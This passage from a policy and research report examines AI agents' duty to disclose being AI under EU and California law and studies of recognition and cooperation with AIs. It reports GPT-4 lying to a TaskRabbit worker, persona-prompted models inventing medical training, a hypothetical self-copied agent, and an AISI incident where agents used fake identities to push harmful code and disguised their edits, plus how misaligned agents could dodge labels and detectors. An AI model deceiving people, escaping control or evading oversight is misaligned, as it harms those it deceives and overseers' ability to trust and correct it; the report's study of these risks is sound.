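The duty is less certain for a person who assembles an agent at home. The provider of a complete system has the duty even if the system is released under an open-source licence, but the supplier of a component that isn't itself an AI system has no duty under Article 50. Responsibility then seems to fall on whoever turns the parts into an agent and puts it into service. The European Commission gives a company or other organisation as its example of someone who builds a system for their own use, and doesn't say whether a hobbyist counts.

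A provider outside the EU still has the duty if it puts the agent on the EU market, and it can have the duty if someone uses the agent's output in the EU. Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there shouldn't be enough by itself to bind a foreign provider that never offered the agent in the EU. If an agent sold only in the United States emails the Viennese locksmith for an American with a flat in the city, the provider could call this use incidental. An authority could answer that a company selling an agent with an email account should foresee that the agent will write to people abroad. The guidelines don't settle this, and they leave authorities free to treat the output itself as breaching the Act.

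The last variation is an agent that has copied itself to an outside server and that nobody is using. California's law doesn't cover this case. Article 50(1) covers it somewhat better, because the provider of a released agent must build in disclosure before putting it on the market or into service. But the continuing duty applies to the system "as placed on the market or put into service", so the provider may not be responsible for a copy that has since changed. The Article is even harder to apply to a model that its developer never released. The Act excludes research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

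### Enforcement and penalties

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce Article 50 for most AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office enforces it when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office also oversees AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A model developer's own agent would therefore normally come under the AI Office, while a start-up's agent built on another company's model would come under a national authority.

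Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The locksmith wouldn't have to show that he lost money, as a private plaintiff in California would. He would only be asking the authority to act, though, and any fine would be a public penalty, not compensation for him. He would also have to discover that an AI had written to him, which is unlikely if the job was real and the customer paid.

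The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €2 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million. The European Commission explains that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €60,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated. For EU institutions, the maximum is €750,000.

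Providers of agents have less official help than providers of image generators. Companies can follow the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content to show that they meet the marking and labelling duties, but the code doesn't cover the duty in Article 50(1). Existing agents also got no extra time. Every interactive system had to identify itself from 2 August 2026, while generative systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

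Neither the AI Office nor a national authority appears to have announced a case about an agent that failed to identify itself. Regulators began with other parts of the Act. Mondaq reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

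## Would the person asked actually see a true label?

People nearly always notice a prominent label, but an AI that needs their help may not show one. It might pose as a person or send its request through a human who doesn't mention the AI. Even when the label is there, a helper could miss it or not believe it.

### AI systems that pose as people

Language models usually acknowledge being AI unless someone tells them to play a person. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered four questions about its expertise, such as how it had gained its knowledge, under six sets of instructions. The two neutral sets were a blank one and one that described a helpful AI assistant. The other four gave the model a career as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical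 musician. Another AI model judged whether each of the 19,200 answers acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that an AI was speaking. Diep labelled a sample of 177 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 168.

Under neutral instructions, models acknowledged being AI in more than 99 percent of answers. Under the professional personas, the average fell to 36.2 percent, ranging from 24.0 percent for the neurosurgeon to 60.1 percent for the financial advisor. On the first question, models with the neurosurgeon persona acknowledged it in only 3.8 percent of answers, and some gave false accounts of medical school and surgical training.

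In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon persona and changed the wording around it. When Diep added a sentence telling the model to be honest if anyone asked what it really was, disclosure rose from 22.7 to 66.6 percent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 percent, and telling the model it was roleplaying lowered it to 12.4 percent.

Whether a model says it is an AI therefore depends heavily on its instructions. A model that readily identifies itself in a plain chat window may stop when a customer tells it "You are Maria, an experienced office manager". Model size predicted disclosure poorly, so choosing a larger model doesn't solve the problem. The effect of the added sentence also varied by model, from an 8-point fall in disclosure to an 89.5-point rise. A provider that must disclose at every first contact would do better to have its software attach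 the notice than to rely on the model to write it.

These results don't measure misaligned intent, because the models were following prompts that gave them a human biography. None of the four questions directly asked whether they were AIs, and a direct question might have produced more honest answers. Diep also didn't test closed commercial models.

In a well-known case from 2023, ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had a pre-release version of GPT-4 hire a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit. The job was to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The worker opened the account and solved a further puzzle, then asked jokingly whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 denied it and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved another puzzle.

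ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that GPT-4 had a lot of help. The researchers chose the task, including the plan to hire a human. They supplied the TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it, and one of them operated the browser by hand on the model's instructions. When GPT-4 proposed handing a puzzle to another copy of itself, a researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve it. But the model seems to have produced both the lie and the decision to conceal that it was a robot, because ARC Evals marks the text that a human wrote and marked neither of these. The plan failed because the puzzle expired before GPT-4 could submit the answer.

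The worker believed the lie, or at least carried on. We can't know whether the truth would have changed anything, because by then the worker had already finished the paid job and was still willing to do small extras.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and in ten of those runs agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited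 its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people it contacted were real. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone or given it the identities, whereas GPT-4 got its false name from the researchers.

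The maintainer could reject the code without knowing an AI had written it, because reviewing code is part of the job. A courier can't inspect a parcel job in the same way.

### Requests passed on by a person

An AI doesn't need to lie about being an AI if a person makes the request for it. Article 50(1) doesn't require someone who passes on an AI's request to mention the AI, so the label may reach only the go-between. Helpers further along the chain can't discover the AI by the usual methods, because the go-between sounds human on the phone, can prove their identity and can truthfully deny being a machine. A helper would have to ask who originally wanted the job done, and the go-between may not know.

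### Labels that people miss or doubt

When an AI does display a label, most people seem to notice it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group saw an AI label on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it, and 97.8 percent of them recalled it afterwards. So did 29.5 percent of a group that had seen no label, which means that some people were guessing or misremembering. The correction is small, however. If people who missed the label claimed to have seen it at the same rate, the share who really noticed was still about 97 percent:

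(97.8 − 29.5) / (100 − 29.5) ≈ 97 percent

This is probably close to the upper limit. A line at the top of an email is easier to miss than a permanent banner, and someone looking through job offers may read less carefully than a paid participant.

These participants learned very little from the label, since 98 to 99 percent of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The label didn't make the bot less persuasive either. Attitudes moved 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and 12.6 points without it. A third group saw the label and the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their attitudes moved only 6.3 points. Persuading someone is different from asking for help, but the result suggests that learning the purpose of a request might affect a helper more than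 learning that an AI made it.

People also tend to believe an AI label, even a false one. In the experiment in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), researchers labelled some players as AI, though all were human. Only 204 of 2,227 players, or 9.2 percent, later said they had doubted the labels. The researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't correctly recall the labels, so this figure covers only people who had noticed them. Trust might be lower on a site such as RentAHuman, where the labels for posters are unreliable.

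### Recognising an AI without a label

Helpers who see no label must judge for themselves, and in written conversations they often get it wrong. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang, participants chose it over the human 73 percent of the time. They chose it 36 percent of the time when it was given no such character and was mainly instructed to convince them that it was human.

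In Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), 36 judges questioned both a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and did no better than guessing which was human. The sample is small: 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the AI and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had wrongly expected the model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up less of its training data than English and differs greatly between formal and everyday use. Judges did worst when they relied on writing style. They took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, but the model could produce both.

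People did better in some other written tests. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent when the partner was a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that people in group discussions distinguished AIs from humans with 72.1 percent accuracy, although some of the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

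AI speech is easier to recognise in conversation than in recordings. In the conversation tests in *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the most convincing speech system for a human 37.8 percent of the time, and took real English speakers for human 86.7 percent of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners who heard 16 recorded excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones.

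People appear to recognise AIs fastest on live video. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 people in video calls with AI avatars instructed to pose as human. Afterwards, 80.5 percent said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, often because of unnatural movements or an odd voice. The avatars also took almost four seconds on average to reply. The 80.5 percent figure is probably too high, because the researchers asked participants how long they had taken to realise that their partner was an AI, which told them that it was one.

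An AI posing as human can write instead of appearing on video. Its helpers may also be worse at spotting it than the judges in Turing tests, who know that a machine may be present and are looking for it. Outside the laboratory, people rarely ask whether they are talking to an AI. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients of an Indian crisis helpline and its human counsellors. Clients suspected that they were talking to an AI in 1.5 percent of the conversations, and the monthly share rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025.

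The counsellors usually answered these suspicions by assuring clients that they were human. After this assurance, 54.8 percent of clients became less suspicious and another 27.6 percent moved on. The assurances were true, but an AI could send the same message. People in a crisis may have little energy to check who is replying, so someone considering a stranger's job offer might be more sceptical.

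### An AI that ignores the law

The main objection to relying on labels is that disclosure laws bind people and companies, while a misaligned AI seeking power would have strong reason to ignore them. An agent willing to deceive a maintainer with invented identities won't label itself just because a statute requires it. The law might even help such an agent, because if labels deter people from helping honest agents, dishonest ones will have less competition for the remaining helpers.

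Developers could train models to identify themselves as AI out of habit, so that disclosure doesn't depend on a decision to obey the law. A model with a harmful goal might still keep the habit, because misalignment may not affect everything it does. EU law also puts some responsibility on companies that later alter a model's habits. The European Commission says that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name.

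There is only weak evidence that training would reliably make AIs disclose what they are. Diep's neurosurgeon models failed to disclose in a third of their answers even when explicitly permitted to be honest. AISI hadn't told its agents not to manipulate people, because earlier models with alignment training hadn't clearly needed that instruction, but one agent invented identities. Training that can fail during a difficult exercise offers little protection against an AI with a strong reason to hide what it is.

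A provider can also set the model's email software to label every message, so that the model can't choose to leave the label out. This works whatever the model's goals are, as long as the model has no other way to reach people. The agent in AISI's test had open internet access and created its own accounts. Automatic labels could therefore restrain a misaligned agent only while it works inside its provider's software.

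Platforms could try to detect unlabelled agents, but today's software makes too many mistakes for them to act on its results alone. Barrington and colleagues ran existing detectors on their video calls. The best text detector had an equal error rate of 8 percent for one company's avatars and 23 percent for another's. An equal error rate of 8 percent means that the detector misses 8 percent of AIs and wrongly flags 8 percent of humans. If 10 of the 1,000 requesters on a hiring site were undisclosed AIs, a detector with that error rate would catch about nine of them but also wrongly flag about 79 people.

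Phone calls raise similar problems. *FEND* (2026), which covers software that detects AI on phone lines, warns that an operator can easily evade detection by changing the pacing of the conversation, and that a system that mistakes a person for a machine may talk over them or hang up. It recommends using detection in addition to disclosure, not in place of it.

Platforms can also respond to reports. After the incident with the maintainer, GitHub, the site the agent used, worked with AISI to remove what the agent left behind and notify the users it interacted with. By then, the maintainer had already had to deal with the fake identities.

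If agents had electronic credentials proving whom they act for, helpers could check them before agreeing to help. A misaligned agent acting for nobody couldn't honestly obtain these credentials, but it could avoid needing them by claiming to be a person. Preventing that would mean asking human requesters to prove that they are human, which brings back Lamo and Calo's concern about anonymity.

An agent might also borrow or steal a real person's credentials. The researchers gave GPT-4 a working account, a phone number and a bank card, and a hiring site might not require much more. Credentials would probably be most useful on sites that verify every requester and hold a named person responsible for what an agent does there. Even these sites couldn't detect an AI working through a human go-between, because the human would pass the checks.

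Once honest AIs routinely label their requests, a missing label becomes better evidence that the requester is human. Suppose that 50 of 100 requests come from AIs and none has a label. A reader who knows this should put the chance that a given request comes from an AI at 50 percent. If a law then leads 45 of those AIs to label their requests, only five of the 55 unlabelled requests, about 9 percent, come from AIs. The five AIs that still hide benefit, because readers have less reason to suspect them.

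Research on labelled content suggests that labelling some items can make people trust the unlabelled ones more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which only some items carried a warning, and people found the others more credible even after the researchers had explained how they assigned the warnings. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise warns that labels may increase trust in inaccurate unlabelled text, because readers assume a person wrote it.

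*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when the researchers attributed it to an AI, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Helpers on a site where both people and AIs offer jobs would also see a mixture. If they respond to job offers as these participants did to profiles, they would trust an AI agent more if it dishonestly left off its label.

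Routine labelling could still help people who discover that an AI has concealed what it is. They would know it had broken a rule, which would give them a reason to stop helping and report it. But they would have to recognise the AI first, and people often fail to spot one in written messages.

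## Do people cooperate less with a partner they are told is a machine?

People often cooperate less with a partner they are told is a machine. In the experiment that best isolates the effect of the label, calling a partner a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. But the effect wasn't detectable in the first round, when players were in much the same position as a stranger deciding on a parcel job. Later experiments have found larger drops, smaller drops or no drop, depending on the game, the country and whether the players could talk.

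### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, which most of these experiments use, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect before learning the other's choice. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, used the following payoffs, in points that they later converted into money:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, partner gets 3 | You get 0, partner gets 5 |
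| You defect | You get 5, partner gets 0 | You get 1, partner gets 1 |

In a single game, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game creates a reason to cooperate. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect once, and then defects for ever. After each round, there is a probability δ that the game continues. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting at once earns 5 points now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

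3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5

Players therefore benefit from cooperating if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing and their partner reacts to what they do. People may doubt that a machine reacts this way, or may not care how it fares.

### Fifty rounds with true and false labels

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), ran the experiment with misleading labels that el-Showk described. They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person kept the same partner for at least 50 rounds, in one of the four combinations of partner and label:

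| | Told the partner is human | Told the partner is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot partner | 160 people | 188 people |

The bots ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. It isn't a language model, and the last session took place in January 2018, before ChatGPT was released.

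Participants cooperated in 46 percent of decisions with bots and 41 percent with humans, counting both those who were told the truth about their partner and those who were misled. The gap arose mostly because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, while the bots kept it steady.

The label more than cancelled this advantage. People cooperated less with a partner they were told was a bot throughout the 50 rounds, and the regression showed no sign that this penalty shrank with experience. Bots labelled as bots did worse than humans labelled as humans until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

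Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested whether advice could reduce the bias. They told 190 further participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those told only that their partner was a bot. The advice was plausible, since people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

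Part of the gap in later rounds may come from changes in the bots' behavior. S++ lowers its expected payoff when a partner keeps defecting, and then becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Labelled bots met more defection, so their expected payoffs fell further than those of unlabelled bots. By round 50, people may have been reacting both to the label and to a bot that had become less cooperative because of it. The early rounds give a cleaner estimate of the label's own effect.

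### The first three rounds

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated the label's effect on cooperation separately for each of the first three rounds. In rounds 2 and 3, they also accounted for how often the partner had cooperated so far. Their coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting.

Raising e to the power of a coefficient turns it into an odds ratio. In round 2 the coefficient was 0.47, and e^0.47 is about 1.60, so the odds of cooperating were 60 percent higher with a supposed human than with a supposed bot. If half of players cooperate with a supposed human, the odds are 1. The odds with a supposed bot are then 1/1.60 = 0.625, which means that about 38 percent cooperate. The last three columns apply the same arithmetic to each round:

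| Round | Coefficient ± standard error | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval | Cooperation with a "bot" if 50% cooperate with a "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 ± 0.15 | 1.14 | 0.85 to 1.53 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.47 ± 0.16 | 1.60 | 1.17 to 2.19 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 1.49 | 1.09 to 2.04 | 40% |

A one-off request resembles round 1 more than round 50, because the stranger who receives a parcel offer sees any label but has no experience of how the requester behaves. If the first-round estimate carried over, disclosure would reduce acceptances by about three in every hundred requests, and perhaps by none. The ten-point penalty would be a better estimate for a helper who does repeated jobs for the same AI.

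The first-round result is too imprecise to rule out a penalty, though. An odds ratio of 1.53, the top of the interval, would mean a fall in cooperation from 50 to about 40 percent, which is as large as the penalty over the whole game. The intervals for the first two rounds also overlap, so the penalty could seem to grow only by chance.

The first of 50 rounds is also not quite the same as a single encounter. Someone who would exploit a machine they met only once might still begin by cooperating, because that could benefit them in later rounds.

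### Games played only once

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play only once, which removed the incentive to cooperate now to encourage cooperation later. The AI partners cooperated at the same rates as earlier human players. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49 percent of people cooperated with a human and 36 percent with an AI.

This 13-point gap suggests a penalty can appear in a first encounter, but the statistical evidence is modest. Karpus and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

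The evidence from their trust game is much stronger. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or pass the decision to the second player, who can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so betraying the first player earned the second an extra 60 cents. When the first player was human, 75 percent of second players shared the points, compared with 34 percent when the first player was an AI.

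The AI label made little difference when players had no chance to exploit a cooperative partner. The table includes three other games. In chicken, mutual defection leaves both players with nothing. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner costs a player money. In the reciprocity game, the partner takes a risk out of kindness before the final decision.

| Decision | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Can the player gain by exploiting a cooperative partner? |
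|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | Yes |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | Yes |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | Yes |
| Reciprocity game, final decision | 43% | 22% | Yes |
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | No |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | No |

The gaps in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. People seem as willing to rely on an AI as on a person when they expect to benefit, but less willing to give something up for an AI.

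The penalty also differs between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players cooperated at almost the same rate with humans (41 percent) and AIs (42 percent). Among second players in the trust game, 66 percent shared with a human and 56 percent with an AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a moderate penalty. The gap was clearly smaller than the American one, so the penalty in one country may not predict the penalty in another. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, so they may not reflect attitudes now that language models are common.

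### Games with language models

In their review of the field, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) call lower cooperation with machines a recurrent finding, but add that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation. Experiments with language models have also had mixed results.

Jiang and colleagues had 30 participants each play 50 rounds against a supposed human, 50 against a supposed language model and 50 against a supposed rule-based program. All three partners were GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated 54.0 percent of the time with the "human", 47.7 percent with the "language model" and 47.5 percent with the "rule-based" program. The machine labels therefore lowered cooperation by about six percentage points, and the kind of machine made little difference.

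The 30 participants were 18 to 29 years old, and 23 of them used language models almost every day, so familiarity evidently didn't remove the penalty. But the sample was small, and the players couldn't communicate, whereas an AI agent looking for help has to write to people.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let players chat. In their experiment at two British universities, 234 people played seven repeated games, either with another person or with GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI. After each round there was an 80 percent chance that the game would continue, well above the 35 percent needed for cooperation to be worthwhile under the game's payoffs.

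Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 percent. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points less with another human than with the AI. This difference was only marginally significant overall and was indistinguishable from zero in the last three games.

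Every label was true, so this result combines the effect of the label with the effect of how the partner played, and it doesn't show that the label was harmless. GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first. People might have cooperated with it even more if they had thought it was human. The human pairs also had 40 seconds for each chat, while people with an AI partner had 120, to allow for delays in its replies.

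For an AI looking for help, the comparison between truthfully labeled AI and human partners may still matter more than the separate effect of the label. An AI that must disclose what it is can make up for the label's penalty by writing persuasively and keeping its word. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent of people who chatted with the AI before every round followed a strategy of always cooperating, compared with 15 percent of people with a human partner. They warn that cooperation broke down in so few games that the strategies are hard to tell apart.

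So the penalty appears to have persisted since language models arrived, at least in games without conversation. Anwar and Georgalos also cite three 2025 papers in which cooperation fell when people knew they faced an AI. It is less clear what happens when a current model can talk, because finding out would take a test like theirs with false labels added. But *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) suggests that labels don't predict cooperation when people see only anonymous totals for their group, though the group's behaviour does.

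### Why people hold back

Karpus and colleagues (2021) found little support for the simplest explanation, that people cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to let them down. They asked players to predict their partner's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59 percent expected a human to cooperate and 52 percent expected an AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. Among players who expected cooperation, 71 percent cooperated with a human but only 54 percent with an AI. The gap was largest for the second player in the trust game, who didn't need to predict the partner's choice because the partner had already cooperated.

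In repeated games, people also form expectations about whether cooperating now will be rewarded later. Someone who thinks a machine follows a fixed program has little reason to build goodwill with it. This could explain why Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people cooperated less with partners they were told were machines in rounds 2 and 3, even after accounting for the partner's earlier choices. But people may also feel less obliged to return a machine's cooperation. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish this sense of obligation from simply responding to what a partner does, and the round-by-round figures can't show which of the two was weaker.

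Guilt is a better-supported explanation. In the reciprocity game, people who took everything from a kind partner felt less guilty if the partner was an AI. The comparison between countries also fits. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. But these reports came after the game and only from people who had exploited their partner, so they don't prove that guilt held the others back.

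People may also think that nobody loses when they take money from an AI. In a follow-up with 636 participants, Karpus and colleagues told half that the AI earned money for an institution it represented, but participants were still keen to exploit it in the trust game. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that an institution is not the same as a particular person, so the result might change if players knew exactly who would lose the money. An agent that named its customer, as the European Commission asks in its guidelines, would give the helper a particular person to consider.

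People show the same willingness to let machines bear the cost in groups. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment that put people in teams of six that included three AI agents, chosen because they had avoided a shared loss in earlier games. The mixed teams were no more successful at avoiding the loss than all-human teams, but the people in them earned more on average. They apparently benefited from the agents' contributions without using them to make the team safer.

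### How a game differs from a request

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same moment, from the same options and with the same payoffs, and neither asks the other for anything. When an AI asks a person for help, the person can accept, refuse or ignore the request.

The incentives in a paid job are also different. Karpus and colleagues found that people cooperated less with AI where they could earn more by defecting against a cooperative partner. A courier who turns down the parcel job gives up $25, so the same selfishness would give people little reason to refuse an AI's money. The courier is most like the first player in the trust game, who takes a risk hoping the other side will pay, and the AI label didn't reduce first players' cooperation. Yasseri and colleagues also cite experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners whom people assumed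 to be machines.

An unpaid favour is more like the second player's choice, because the helper gives something up and gets no money in return. If people do favours out of guilt or a sense of obligation, the label might reduce help for an AI more here than in paid work. The comparison is still loose, since the second player has just benefited from the partner's trust, while a stranger asked for a favour usually owes the requester nothing.

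Disclosure could even help with some requests. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues limit their conclusion to one kind of disclosure and one kind of cooperation, and they note that people may find it easier to give a bot negative feedback because they needn't worry about embarrassing it.

The games could also understate the penalty, because they give players almost no reason to be suspicious. Players know the rules, researchers run the game, and the most they can lose is a small bonus. A job offer from an unknown AI might be a fraud or part of a crime, and the label might make a helper consider that. Phone calls in which an AI tries to sell something or get a promise test this more directly, since the person who answers can hang up.

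## Do people refuse money, purchases and donations more often when an AI asks?

People sometimes refuse more often when an AI asks, and the drop can be much larger than the ten-point penalty in the prisoner's dilemma. In a 2019 field experiment, a phone bot sold about 80 percent less when it identified itself as a bot at the start of the call than when it didn't. The results for donations are more mixed, partly because experimenters have often left donors to guess who was asking. In a 2026 experiment, chatting with an AI that didn't identify itself increased people's donations by more than three times as much as chatting with a professional fundraiser did, so a modern AI could lose much of that increase by disclosing what it is and still raise as much as a person.

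### Sales calls

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, had chatbots and human workers make highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. They randomly assigned each customer to a chatbot or a human caller, and randomized whether the chatbot disclosed that it was a bot. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, describe the offer as an attractive loan renewal.

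Bots that didn't disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient human callers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent. If proficient callers and undisclosed bots each made 100 sales, inexperienced callers would make about 25 and bots that disclosed at the start about 20. Nearly all of the disclosing bots' disadvantage against proficient callers therefore came from disclosure.

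The 80 percent is a relative fall, so it can't be compared directly with ten percentage points in a game. Suppose five in every 100 customers bought from the undisclosed bot. Disclosure would cut that to one in 100, a fall of only four points. The seller would still have to call about five times as many customers to make the same number of sales, which would be expensive with human callers but not with bots.

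Telling customers they were talking to a machine shortened the calls substantially, and some customers hung up early. But the fall in purchases remained when Luo and colleagues accounted for hang-ups and for customers who didn't respond, so people who stayed on the line must also have bought less.

Customers thought the disclosed bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was as competent as the undisclosed one. Luo and colleagues believe that these impressions made customers curt and less willing to buy. Refusing may also have caused some of the poor ratings, since people who have just turned down an offer have a reason to think badly of the caller. If doubts about competence caused the refusals, disclosure should deter fewer people when the request is a simple errand, because a courier mostly needs an address and a fee, whereas someone renewing a loan relies on the caller to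 explain the terms.

The bots followed a narrow script, and the test took place years before people could hold an open-ended conversation with a language model. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure. Far more people have that experience now, so the same test might show a smaller fall today. But daily use of language models didn't remove the penalty among players in Jiang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

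### Telling people later

Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing late softened the effect. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists four versions of the bot's call: no disclosure, disclosure at the start, disclosure after the conversation and disclosure after the purchase. The release links the 79.7 percent fall to customers who knew "before purchasing", but the figure applies only to disclosure before the conversation.

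Disclosure after the purchase can't change the decision to buy, so the useful comparison is between disclosure at the start of the conversation and disclosure at the end. Customers told at the end had already heard the whole offer and formed an opinion of the caller, probably assuming it was a person. Learning then that it was an AI apparently didn't undo all the effects of the conversation.

This gives a requester a motive to delay the notice. An agent could settle the address, time and fee with a courier and only then mention that it is an AI. Article 50(1) rules this out in the EU by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction. California's law sets no deadline, although a notice that follows the whole pitch might not count as "reasonably designed to inform". If late disclosure deters fewer people, a law without a deadline lets requesters avoid part of whatever deterrent effect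 the notice has.

### Debt collection

Choi and colleagues studied a request that people have more reason to resist, the repayment of an overdue loan. A Chinese online lender used both AI and human callers to press borrowers to repay, and the way it divided the work between them created two experiments. The debts entered collection between April 2021 and the end of 2022. The AI could understand speech, but it sorted each answer into one of seven broad categories and responded with standard scripts.

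The natural experiment came from a cut-off at 300 yuan (about $42) of remaining principal. Debts at or below it stayed with AI callers almost permanently, while larger debts went to human callers by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan should be much like one who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at the cut-off probably comes from the difference in callers (a method called regression discontinuity). Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, counting later payments for slightly less. About a month after the due date, AI callers had recovered nine percentage points less than humans. The gap was still about five points after a year.

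In the deliberate experiment, the lender took a random tenth of larger debts each month and split them in half. Humans made all the calls for one half. AI callers handled the other half from day two to day five, and then humans took over. By day five, collections in the AI half were 12 percentage points behind, about a quarter less than the humans had collected. Human callers then narrowed the gap to two points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30.

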